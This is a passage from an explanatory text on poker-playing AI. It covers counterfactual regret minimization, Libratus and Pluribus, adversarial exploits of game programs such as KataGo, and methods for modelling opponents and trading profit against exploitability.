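where $v^t(I,a)$ is the average payoff from choosing $a$ and then following the current strategy, and $v^t(I)$ is the average payoff from the current mix of actions. Both payoffs carry a weight equal to the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to $I$. The weight leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as if the player had been trying to reach that situation, and this is what makes the regret "counterfactual". Without it, a program that had stopped entering a situation could never learn that it had been playing the situation badly.

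In the Queen example, both copies choose at random on the first iteration, so the first player bets as often with a Jack as with a King. Calling with the Queen then wins 2 chips half the time and loses 2 half the time, averaging 0, while folding always loses the 1 chip already put in the pot. An even mix of the two averages −0.5. Before weighting, calling therefore gains a regret of 0.5 and folding a regret of −0.5, so on the next iteration the program always calls with a Queen. That makes bluffing with a Jack less attractive for the other copy. If it starts betting fewer than one Jack for every three Kings, folding the Queen becomes better, which makes bluffing attractive again. The current strategies can keep swinging like this, but their averages approach an equilibrium, such as the one in which the first player bets every King and a third of the Jacks.

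Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) exploits the program's own earlier play. Before the program plays against people, two copies of it play each other, and each can exploit any predictable pattern the other develops.

Visiting every situation on every iteration takes too long in a large game. Poker programs mostly use a sampling version, Monte Carlo CFR, which simulates one hand at a time and picks one of the two copies to learn from it. The program then goes back over that copy's decisions, works out how much the alternatives would have earned, and updates the regrets. It can do this because it knows both copies' strategies.

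### Libratus prepares a blueprint

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em allows bets of almost any size, which gives it about $10^{161}$ decision points, compared with about $3 \times 10^{14}$ for the fixed-bet version that Cepheus plays. No program could visit all $10^{161}$ even once. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes how Libratus used three modules to deal with this problem.

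The first module built a smaller game, called an abstraction, by treating similar situations as the same. A bet of $101 calls for nearly the same reply as a bet of $100, so the abstraction included only some bet sizes. Most of these came from analysing the bets top programs had made in earlier competitions. Libratus also grouped similar hands, such as a king-high and a queen-high flush, in the last two of the four betting rounds. This reduced 55 million possibilities in the third round to 2.5 million groups, and 2.4 billion in the fourth to 1.25 million. The program then ran Monte Carlo CFR on the smaller game, skipping many actions that already had very negative regrets, which made it about three times as fast. This produced a complete strategy, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint.

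The blueprint alone was not much of an advance on Baby Tartanian8, Brown and Sandholm's winning program from the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It lost to that program by 8 mbb/game, with a 95% margin of error of 15. With the second module added, Libratus won by 63 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 28.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Libratus followed its blueprint in the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, or earlier if little of the hand remained, it worked out a new, more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, without grouping any cards.

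In poker, unlike chess, a program can't analyse the current position without considering how the players reached it. The right play depends on which hands the opponent would have played to this point, and so on what both players would have done in situations that never arose. Earlier programs assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe because an opponent who plays differently can exploit that assumption.

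Brown and Sandholm's safe method adds an imaginary choice at the start of the calculation. The opponent is dealt a random hand and can either play on against the new strategy or take the payoff the blueprint would have given them with that hand. If the new strategy would give a hand more than that payoff, the opponent will play on with it, so the calculation pushes Libratus toward a strategy that leaves no hand better off than before. They proved that if the estimated payoffs are off by at most $\Delta$, the resulting exploitability is at most $2\Delta$ above the lowest achievable by changing the strategy in those parts of the game.

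Libratus relaxed the requirement for hands that an opponent could hold only after making a mistake. A two and a seven of different suits is the worst starting hand, and a player should fold it at once. If someone keeps it anyway, the program can let it do slightly better later, as long as keeping it still loses money overall. This gives the program more freedom to defend against the hands a sensible opponent would have.

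Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit on three smaller poker games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The figures are in mbb/game, and lower is better.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did best in one of the three games but made the strategy nearly ten times as exploitable in another. Safe solving cut exploitability to less than a quarter of its original level in all three. Libratus still used the unsafe method once per hand, when play reached the third round, because it often works well and requires less preparation. It used the safe method after that.

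The second module also handled bets that the abstraction left out. Rounding a $150 bet to $100 or $200 can lead to a seriously wrong reply, so Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with the actual bet included. In another small test game, this reduced exploitability from 1,465 mbb/game to 119. Libratus also scaled its own bet sizes by up to 8% in either direction from hand to hand, so that opponents had to keep adjusting to unfamiliar amounts.

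### Overnight repairs

Libratus still rounded its opponents' bets in most early situations, where solving the rest of the game during play would have taken too long. The third module, the self-improver, reduced the errors from this rounding between sessions. After each day's play, it chose three bet sizes based on which ones the professionals as a group had used most in the first betting round and how far each was from the nearest size in the blueprint. It computed replies to these sizes overnight and added the replies that were ready by morning.

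The professionals were looking for weaknesses, so their choices were a good guide to where the blueprint had gaps. Libratus used those choices to decide where to do more computing, and then computed balanced replies that would work against anyone. A program that models its opponents would have used the same data to estimate how often they bluffed or folded. In *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), Sandholm explains that looking for mistakes in the opponent's strategy would have opened the program to exploitation if the opponent changed strategy.

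One variant of Libratus's self-improver was a partial exception. When the self-improver computed a reply to a new bet size, it usually let the simulated opponent choose a standard size as well. The variant left out the standard size, which amounts to assuming that the opponent always bets the new amount. Brown and Sandholm describe this variant as riskier and "even exploitative", and Libratus used its results only against an opponent who chose the new size most of the time. They therefore write that, "to a first approximation", Libratus did not exploit its opponents.

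### The 2017 match

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the heads-up game: Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. They shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of which depended on how well each did compared with the others. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, about three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player, and finished ahead of all four individually. If the hands are treated as independent, the probability of getting such a result by luck is about 0.0002.

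In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalled the result shocking the poker world. Programs had lost a similar match in 2015, and many players had concluded that computers were still far from threatening them.

Researchers at the University of Alberta had independently developed a similar method for their program, DeepStack. At every decision, DeepStack solved the next part of the hand, using a neural network to estimate what the later parts were worth. It could therefore work out replies to unusual bets from the start of a hand, when Libratus had to round them. DeepStack beat professionals in an online experiment, but Brown and Sandholm point out that those professionals weren't specialists in the heads-up game and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the leading earlier programs. This is a rival team's assessment, but Libratus's win is stronger evidence because it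 played against specialists.

How close Libratus came to equilibrium is uncertain. The exploitability figures come from the small games because calculating the exact figure for the full game was infeasible. The evidence from the full game is that four specialists, who each played about 30,000 hands for money and could compare notes every evening, didn't find a weakness large enough to win the match. The repairs may also have fixed some weaknesses before the professionals could exploit them much.

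### Pluribus and six players

Two years later Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em, the most common form of the game. It learned by playing against copies of itself, with no data from people or other programs. It had no self-improver, and its strategy stayed fixed during the match regardless of its opponents' tendencies.

Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would have cost about $144 to rent. Part of the saving came from giving early iterations less weight. In ordinary CFR, the first iteration, when the program plays at random, counts as much as any later one, so after 1,000 iterations it contributes 1/1,000 of the total. Pluribus at first gave iteration $t$ a weight of $t$, which reduces that share to about 1/500,000.

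Pluribus differed from Libratus mainly in how it looked ahead. Libratus always solved through to the end of the hand, which is too slow with six players. Pluribus stopped partway, so it had to estimate how the rest of the hand would go. A chess program can do this by assigning each position a number, but that fails when moves are hidden. Suppose Alice chooses in rock-paper-scissors, keeps her choice secret, and Bob then replies. If Alice's program looks one move ahead and assumes that Bob will choose at random, with equal odds, then rock, paper and scissors all score 0. The program may then play rock every time, and a real Bob would beat it by switching to paper.

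Pluribus therefore assumed that every player could pick one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it biased toward folding, calling or raising. Any lopsided plan would do badly against at least one of these, so the search favoured balanced ones. Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, not just the one it had. If it bet only with the best possible hand, the others would learn to fold whenever it bet.

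In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, report that they didn't hide which player was the program. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so all the players could track one another's habits. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (48 mbb/game), with a standard error of 25 mbb/game.

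That figure includes a correction for luck, which compares the actual results with Pluribus's expected winnings given the cards dealt and its own random choices. The correction cut the variance by about a factor of nine. Without it, the standard error would have been around 75 mbb/game, and a lead of 48 would have meant little. Even with it, the 95% range runs from about zero to nearly 100, so Pluribus was probably winning, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

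In a second experiment, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands at a table with five copies of Pluribus. The copies beat them by an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15. The copies couldn't collude against the human, because they had no information about who the other players were and didn't adapt to their play.

### Why Pluribus didn't exploit its opponents

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for leaving exploitation out. The first is that a program that departs from equilibrium to exploit its opponents can be exploited in turn, unless it limits itself to certain restricted forms of exploitation. The professionals would have been well placed to do this, since they knew which player was the program and had 12 days to study it.

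The other reason is that modelling an opponent takes too many hands. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that exploitation methods needed too much data to compete with human ability outside small games. Suppose an opponent folds to a certain kind of bet 60% of the time when 50% would be right. The difference reaches twice the standard error only after about 100 such bets. If the situation comes up in one hand out of 100, confirming this one habit of one player takes 10,000 hands, which is the whole length of the match. Equilibrium play, by contrast, profits from outright mistakes starting with the first hand.

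### Why the guarantee fails with more than two players

Equilibrium strategies offer weaker guarantees in six-player poker than in two-player poker. If the two players in a zero-sum game each compute an equilibrium separately and play their part of it, their strategies together also form an equilibrium, but this may not hold with more players.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a place on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. In equilibrium the players are evenly spaced, but there are many ways to space them evenly. Suppose three players choose among the hours on a clock face. Alice has in mind the equilibrium 12, 4 and 8, and goes to 12. Bob has in mind 1, 5 and 9, and goes to 1. Carol has in mind 2, 6 and 10, and goes to 6. Each has played their part in an equilibrium, but Alice and Bob are next to each other,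 and Alice would do better at 9 or 10. If all three choose an evenly spaced arrangement at random and then a random place within it, they will be evenly spaced in one game out of 72 on average.

A player in the Lemonade Stand Game has to anticipate the others. *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition*, by Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, describes two contests, in 2009 and 2010, in which teams from universities and companies entered programs to play the game. The organizers wanted to learn how a player should cooperate and with whom, which no equilibrium calculation can settle.

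Finding an equilibrium is also harder with more players. The proof for regret matching relied on one player's loss being the other's gain, but with three players, either opponent can gain from a loss. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) ran CFR on a three-player version of Kuhn poker with five cards. CFR's strategies came close to equilibrium within the first several hundred iterations and then got significantly worse.

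Solving parts of a hand during play also loses its guarantee. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, tested simple re-solving in three-player games and measured the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy. That gain rose noticeably after 80% of the updates in Kuhn poker and 12% in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game. With the standard method from two-player poker, it did so after only 29% and 2%. Li and Huang also proved a limit on how much harm an update can do, which a program can calculate before deciding whether to keep the update. Pluribus had no such check, but these results come from toy games and don't show how often its own search went wrong.

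Brown and Sandholm doubted that equilibrium was the right goal for six players and aimed for Pluribus to beat strong people in practice. CFR does keep some useful properties with any number of players, such as dropping actions that are always worse than some alternative. But the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results, which come from a shorter test than Libratus faced. The 13 professionals averaged about 3,800 hands each, roughly an eighth of what each of Libratus's opponents played.

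### Strong programs that people learned to beat

Playing against copies of itself can make a program very strong without bringing it near equilibrium. In the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, programs beat top players, but with experience, people learned to beat them. Brown and Sandholm suggest this happened because the training methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even though both games are two-player zero-sum (in Dota 2, each "player" is a team of five).

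The StarCraft II program AlphaStar beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in matches that its developer, DeepMind, revealed in January 2019. Komincz then won a live game against a newer version, which had to move its view around the map as people do. He repeatedly threatened its base with a few units in a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept pulling its whole army back, which gave him time to build a winning force. One game is weak evidence, especially against a different version, but a program near equilibrium should not have repeated such an exploitable response.

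Go fits Brown and Sandholm's account less well. In 2019 they listed it among the games in which programs had surpassed people by approximating an equilibrium. Go has no hidden information, so an equilibrium player doesn't need to randomize, only to find a best move in every position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed how rough the approximation could be. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games.

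The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing good Go. It let KataGo surround one of its groups of stones, then surrounded the encircling stones, and KataGo tended to miss the danger until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the same strategy and beat KataGo consistently without a computer's help during the games. KataGo had become stronger than any human by playing against itself, but that training gave little incentive to try such an odd strategy, so KataGo didn't learn to defend against it.

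Like KataGo, Libratus and Pluribus learned from self-play, and the guarantee for CFR applies in full only to two-player games that a computer can process without abstraction. The poker programs differ from KataGo only in degree. CFR works through the alternatives to each action a copy takes, including moves that neither copy currently favours, and Libratus recalculated its replies when an opponent did something new. KataGo also searches during play, but it relies on a neural network to judge each position, and the network made the same error every time.

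### Poker programs in 2026

The strongest programs have improved since these matches. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that combines equilibrium-finding with deep learning, beat Slumbot, the last winner of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call it the strongest no-limit hold'em program. They work for the company that makes it, but *PokerSkill* (2026), a paper about a competing approach, also treats it as the state of the art. General-purpose language models still lost to it heavily in March 2026.

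GTO Wizard AI doesn't model its opponents or adjust to them either. Provost and colleagues note that a match against it therefore reveals bad actions but not reasonable actions chosen in the wrong proportions, such as folding Queens too often in Kuhn poker. They would like to add opponent modelling to the benchmark so that it can detect both.

Professionals study with solvers, programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies, but have added opponent modelling back themselves. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, the former professional Liv Boeree said that high-stakes players who refused to use solvers mostly got left behind. Poker programs have also changed some of the professionals' habits. Pluribus, for example, often opened a betting round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, which players had long thought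 a beginner's mistake.

Most top human players mix equilibrium play with exploitation. Some teachers recommend starting a tournament close to equilibrium and departing from it only after watching the opponents for a while. Igor Kurganov, a former professional, says that players exploit less when they think their opponents are at least as good as they are.

Solvers now help with exploitation too. *GTO Wizard Launches Major Updates to its PLO Solver* (Pitt, 2026) describes a feature called nodelocking in the company's solver for Omaha, a hold'em variant with four private cards per player. The user enters the mistakes an opponent makes at particular points in a hand, and the solver computes how to exploit them. The user still has to identify those mistakes, often from a few hundred hands or fewer.

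## Building a model of a poker opponent from few hands

Since the 1990s, researchers have built programs that try to identify an opponent's mistakes during a match. A simple table of counts can be enough in rock-paper-scissors, but in poker the table fills slowly and has gaps.

### Hidden cards, luck and rare situations

In rock-paper-scissors, players see every move, but poker players usually don't show their cards when they fold or when everyone else folds to their bet. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) gives an example in which the program always has a Queen and the opponent has a King or a Jack. If the program folds to a big bet, it can't determine whether to count the bet as one made with a King or a Jack.

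The cards that players reveal are a biased sample, because players tend to fold weak hands. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) describes how this can mislead Vexbot, a program that relies on observed frequencies. Vexbot can come to expect its opponent to win every showdown, so it folds too often and misses the showdowns that would correct the error.

Luck makes it hard to tell whether a model is working. Southey and colleagues suggest that a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands. If results varied as much as Pluribus's did before the correction for luck, the standard error over 300 hands would be more than 400 mbb/game, over eight times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

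Situations also rarely repeat. Shannon's machine had only eight to learn about, but a program playing full-size hold'em will almost certainly never encounter the same one twice. It therefore has to group situations, or assume that an opponent's play in one helps predict their play in others.

### Counting actions

*Opponent Modeling in Poker* (Billings, Papp and colleagues, 1998) describes Loki, a program for full-size limit hold'em with up to ten players. For each opponent, Loki keeps 36 counts of folds, calls and raises, separated by which of the four betting rounds the action came in and whether it cost nothing, one bet or more than one bet. According to Papp (1998), the early version ignored the cards revealed at showdowns and blended an opponent's frequencies with default values until it had 20 observations of a given kind of situation.

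Loki uses the counts to estimate which two cards the opponent has in the current hand. After the first three shared cards, there are 1,081 possible combinations. Loki gives each combination a weight, which at first depends on how often the opponent plays such cards at all. Whenever the opponent acts in a way that would be unusual with a combination, Loki lowers its weight.

Suppose the shared cards are the three of hearts, four of clubs and jack of hearts, and the opponent bets. Their record suggests they usually need a hand strength of about 0.6 to bet, on a scale from 0 to 1. The queen and ten of spades were a likely holding before, with a weight of 0.90, but their strength is now 0.22, so the weight drops to about 0.01. The ace and jack of clubs keep their weight of 1. Loki uses the revised weights to calculate how likely its own hand is to be best, then chooses an action by fixed betting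 rules.

In one test, a copy of Loki with opponent modelling played nine copies of a basic version. It won about $5,000 over 100,000 hands with bets of $2 and $4, or about 5 cents a hand. Modelling clearly helped, but the opponents were nearly identical to the program modelling them and never changed their play, and the test was hundreds of times longer than a typical match against a person.

Norris and Watson (2013) note that many people who play online also use a display of each opponent's action frequencies and change their strategy when they see something unusual.

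### Updating beliefs about whole strategies

*Bayes' Bluff*, which Southey and colleagues first presented in 2005, treats each complete strategy the opponent might be using as a hypothesis. After every hand, the program multiplies a strategy's probability by how likely that strategy made the opponent's actions, then rescales so that the total is 1. If a showdown reveals the opponent's cards *D*, the likelihood of strategy $\beta$ is proportional to

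$$\prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D),$$

where $\beta(b_i \mid D)$ is the probability of the opponent's *i*th action with those cards. If the cards stay hidden, the program adds up the same product over every holding the opponent could have had:

$$\sum_{D'} \prod_i \beta(b_i \mid D').$$

The program can therefore learn something from folded hands.

In a small Kuhn poker example, the program plays second and assigns equal probability to the opponent being cautious or a bluffer. Both types bet every King. The cautious type also bets 10% of Jacks, and the bluffer bets 50%.

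| Program's card | What happens | Probability if cautious | Probability if a bluffer | Updated chance of a bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Opponent bets, program folds | 0.55 | 0.75 | 58% |
| Queen | Both pass, opponent shows a Jack | 0.45 | 0.25 | 43% |
| King | Opponent bets, program calls, opponent shows a Jack | 0.05 | 0.25 | 79% |

In the first hand, the opponent is equally likely to be dealt a Jack or a King, and bets without the program seeing the card. A cautious player would bet with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 1 = 0.55, and a bluffer with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75. The bet therefore raises the probability that the opponent is a bluffer from 50% to 0.75/(0.55 + 0.75), or 58%. If the program had seen a Jack, the probability would have risen to 83%, but a King would have left it at 50% because both types always bet a King.

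Calling a bet with a Queen is worthwhile if the opponent bets more than a third of their Jacks. Averaged over the two types, that share is 30% at the start, so the program folds. The average is just under a third after the first hand and 27% after the second, so the program still folds. After the third hand it is 42%, and the program should call from then on. Ganzfried and Sun prove that the program loses nothing by responding to this average instead of the full set of probabilities.

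The program has changed its play because of a single visible bluff, though even a cautious player bluffs with one Jack in ten. Compared with folding, each call with a Queen will lose an average of 0.64 chips against a cautious opponent and gain 0.33 against a bluffer.

Southey and colleagues used 1,000 sampled strategies instead of two and tested them in full-size limit hold'em and in Leduc hold'em, a small game they devised with two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each Leduc player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. For the full game, an expert described strategies with a few numbers, such as how strong a hand the player needs to open the betting and how often they bluff compared with equilibrium. A bluff in one situation then raises the estimate of bluffing in every situation, so the same situation doesn't have to come up twice.

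In 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, the Bayesian programs won more than Vexbot did from the same opponents. In the full game, the two approaches did about equally well, apart from a small Bayesian advantage near the end. The researchers drew these opponents from the distribution the Bayesian program started with, which they call the best possible case for it. A real opponent might not resemble any of the program's 1,000 strategies. The program can still quickly assign a high probability to one of them, because that strategy only has to fit the opponent's play better than the other 999 do. When the opponent played the Leduc equilibrium, a single strategy dominated the program's estimate within 20 hands.

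Hoehn and colleagues found that even in Kuhn poker, a program could not practically learn to exploit an opponent fully within a small number of hands, though it could soon do better than equilibrium play. They also found that some equilibrium strategies reveal more about the opponent than others, so a program can learn faster by starting with the more revealing ones, without giving up the equilibrium guarantee.

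### Starting from equilibrium

A program can also begin by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, and adjust as evidence arrives. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, give the equilibrium as much weight as five observed actions. If equilibrium play takes action *a* with probability $p_a$, and the opponent has taken it $c_a$ times out of *n*, the estimate is

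$$\frac{5p_a + c_a}{5 + n}.$$

Suppose an equilibrium strategy raises half the time in some situation, and the opponent has raised 3 times out of 10. The estimate of the opponent's raising frequency is 37%. After 30 raises out of 100, it would be 31%.

These frequencies don't show which hands the opponent raises with. The program assumes that an opponent who raises 30% of the time raises with their best 30% of hands. This is a cautious guess because a player who raised with worse hands would be easier to beat. The program then computes a best response to the whole estimated strategy and repeats the process every 50 hands.

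Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the method in full-size limit hold'em against three programs that had done badly in recent competitions. Each match had 3,000 hands, which the programs then replayed with the cards swapped to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives average winnings in mbb/game.

| Opponent | Approximate equilibrium | With opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
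| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

The modelling program achieved this even though it played the approximate equilibrium for the first 1,000 hands while it collected data. Those 1,000 hands alone are several times as many as Southey and colleagues expected a person to play.

In a match against a program that always raised, the modelling program reached the last betting round of hand 1,006 with nothing better than a ten. Its model allowed for the possibility that the opponent also had a weak hand, but it had little data on how the opponent responded to raises at that point, because equilibrium play seldom led there. It therefore predicted the opponent's response from the equilibrium strategy, which would fold weak hands. The modelling program kept raising, the opponent raised back, and the modelling program lost a large pot. Its results against this opponent got worse for several hundred hands before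 they improved.

### Choosing among prepared replies

If a program can't collect enough data to estimate an opponent's whole strategy, it can prepare several strategies in advance and learn during play only which one works best. Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, prepared replies to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, using at least 8.4 million hands from each program with all the cards visible. They limited how much a perfect opponent could win from each reply. During a match, their program mixes the replies using a version of exponential weights. After each hand, it estimates how the replies would have done with other private cards, which reduces the effect of luck.

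Bard and colleagues ran the program against entrants from the 2011 competition. They had not prepared any of its replies for these opponents. With four replies to choose from, the program won an average of 317 mbb/game, compared with 277 for its closest rival. With a larger set, it averaged only 290. A larger set is more likely to include a good reply, but the program needs more hands to find it.

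The approach worked well against a varied group of programs, several of them very weak. But the matches lasted 3,000 hands, and the program depended on millions of earlier hands played by similar opponents.

### AlphaExploitem

People had to decide which counts or strategies the earlier programs would use. Newer programs train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to find useful information in the record of past hands. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) extends AlphaHoldem, a program that learns by playing its earlier versions and considers only the current hand.

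AlphaExploitem's input includes every action and revealed card from its completed hands against the opponent. One transformer turns each past hand into a short list of numbers, and a second combines these lists into a summary of the session. The program combines the summary with its current cards and the betting so far, and outputs a probability for each action. The network doesn't change during a match, so the program adapts only through the growing record of hands.

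To learn how to use the record, the program trained in 100-hand sessions against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and scripted players with obvious faults. For example, one scripted Leduc player raises 95% of the time, and another folds 95% of the time when it can.

In Leduc hold'em, AlphaExploitem won about 1.0 big blind a hand (1,000 mbb/game) from the scripted players, while an AlphaHoldem-style program that trained only against its own earlier versions won about 0.5. In Kuhn poker, AlphaExploitem won 0.38 and the AlphaHoldem-style program won 0.03. The Kuhn comparison overstates AlphaExploitem's advantage, because the AlphaHoldem-style program did worse than equilibrium play, which earns 0.08.

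The table gives more detailed results in big blinds per hand. "Familiar" opponents are the scripted players from training, and "new" ones are scripted players that appeared only in testing. The last row averages what a best response would earn against each opponent.

| | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, new | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
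| Same program, past hands masked | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best response | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Masking the past hands removes about half of AlphaExploitem's winnings in Leduc hold'em and about three quarters in Kuhn poker, so the program does use them. The exact share that depends on them is uncertain, because the network didn't train to play whole sessions without past hands and may play unusually badly when they are missing. However, Murgoci and colleagues also trained a version without the two transformers against the same kinds of opponents, and AlphaExploitem did better than that version.

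Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the program's skill carries over to new opponents. In Leduc hold'em, it won slightly more from new opponents than from familiar ones, but the new ones were also easier to exploit, so its winnings fell from 72% to 60% of what a best response would earn. In Kuhn poker, that share fell from 94% to about half. There were only seven familiar Kuhn opponents, so the program could do well against them by recognizing which one it faced, which is much easier than working out an unfamiliar strategy.

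### StratFormer

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) also used a transformer in Leduc hold'em, but with subtler opponents and more help for the program. At every decision by either player, the network receives the visible cards, the pot, the recent betting and the opponent's rates of folding, calling and raising in five kinds of situation. These rates are much like Loki's counts. The network outputs both a prediction of the opponent's next action and a choice of its own.

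In the first of two training phases, StratFormer mostly played an equilibrium strategy while it learned to predict 50 opponents. In the second, it learned to imitate the best response to each opponent, which a computer can calculate exactly in a game this small. The training also rewarded it for staying near equilibrium against opponents who were close to equilibrium themselves.

The test opponents had six styles, such as calling or raising too often, each in a mild and a strong version. Caen and colleagues made them by changing the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy only where it already chose randomly among several actions. These opponents therefore choose reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, and equilibrium play earns almost nothing from them. The Kuhn player who folds too many Queens makes the same kind of mistake.

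Over 9,000 hands per opponent, StratFormer averaged 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play did with the same cards. It did better against eight of the 12 opponents, but most of the average gain came from the strong version of the "maniac", a player who raises far too often, against which it won an extra 0.82 a hand. Against the other 11, the average gain was only 0.04, roughly a tenth of what a perfect opponent could have won. StratFormer did 0.17 worse than equilibrium play against the mild version of the player who calls too often. Caen and colleagues suggest it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds.

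StratFormer also did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play when its opponent played the equilibrium. A player who expects mostly sensible opponents could easily lose more than they gain by using it.

When Caen and colleagues trained a version of StratFormer with much less emphasis on predicting the opponent, its average gain fell to 0.061 and it lost 0.283 a hand against equilibrium play. Learning to predict opponents seems to help, but this result doesn't show whether it helps the model adapt during a match or gives it a better general style. They didn't test StratFormer with past hands masked.

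### From Leduc hold'em to people

Leduc hold'em has only 936 decision points, so many of them recur within 100 hands, which removes one of the main difficulties of modelling a poker opponent. Training StratFormer also requires exact best responses, which a computer can't realistically calculate for thousands of opponents in full-size poker. Murgoci and colleagues expect that a good range of scripted opponents would also be harder to invent for full-size poker.

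Nearly all the test opponents also kept the same strategy throughout. The exception was a Kuhn player that switched between two styles every 50 hands. None of them responded to being exploited, but people do. When Loki played online, some opponents found weaknesses in its play and changed their strategy to exploit them.

Neither AlphaExploitem nor StratFormer has played people, and there appears to be no published trial of a similar neural program against people in full-size poker. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) presents a method for exploiting opponents in large games, but the method starts from an existing model of the opponent. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) calls the effectiveness of opponent modelling in games with hidden information "quite limited" so far.

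Older modelling programs have played people in the full game. Loki won consistently in online games without real money, but so did versions of it without the full modelling system. Billings and colleagues had too little data to say which versions were better.

In 2008 another program from the University of Alberta, Polaris, played 500-hand matches of limit hold'em against professionals in Las Vegas. Michael Bowling, one of its developers, explained in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine* (2008) that Polaris had a set of playing styles and could choose one to counter its opponent's. Polaris won three matches, lost two and tied one, according to Guinness World Records' *First poker bot to beat human professionals in a live tournament*. A program no better than its opponents could easily get that result by luck.

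Polaris lost early matches and won later ones. The University of Alberta attributed this to learning, but there were too few matches to show a trend. Bowling also said that Polaris's changes of style confused the professionals and made it harder for them to compare notes. Switching styles at random might have given Polaris the same advantage.

To measure how much opponent modelling helps, researchers would have to run the same program against people with and without the modelling. If the results varied as much as Pluribus's did after the correction for luck, detecting a gain of 50 mbb/game would take about 20,000 hands with each version. The total of 40,000 is a third of the hands in Libratus's match, but each person would have to play enough hands for the program to learn from.

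## Limiting the risk of exploitative play

A model built from a few hundred rounds can be wrong, and an accurate one goes out of date if the opponent changes strategy. A program that plays the best response to the model can then lose much more than it stood to gain. Always playing paper against the half-rock player earns 0.25 points a round, but loses 1 point a round if the opponent switches to scissors. A program can instead set a limit on its worst-case loss per round, then look for the most profitable strategy within that limit.

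### Trading profit against exploitability

Suppose the program's exploitability can be at most *e* points a round, where *e* is no more than 1/3. Its best mix against the half-rock player is rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 1/3 + *e* and scissors with probability 1/3 − *e*. Paper earns 0.25 points on average against this opponent and scissors −0.25, so moving *e* of the probability from scissors to paper gains *e*/2 points a round.

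Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program exploits an opponent who favors rock by playing paper with probability 1/3 + *e*, rock with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 1/3 - *e*. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the program wins 1/3 of the time and loses 1/3 + *e* of the time, so it loses an average of *e* points a round. It loses the same amount to an opponent who always plays paper, and gains an average of 2*e* against one who always plays rock.

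No other mix within the limit gains more. The gain is always a quarter of the difference between the probabilities of paper and scissors, and the limit caps that difference at 2*e*. The probability of paper can exceed that of rock by at most *e*, or an opponent who always played scissors would win more than *e* from the program. Likewise, the probability of rock can exceed that of scissors by at most *e*, or an opponent who always played paper would win more than *e*.

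At *e* = 1/3, the program plays paper two thirds of the time, rock one third, and never scissors. It earns 1/6 of a point a round, which is two thirds of the maximum gain, at one third of the maximum exploitability. To gain more, it has to replace rock with paper, and each further increase in exploitability then adds only a quarter as much gain as an equal increase did below *e* = 1/3.

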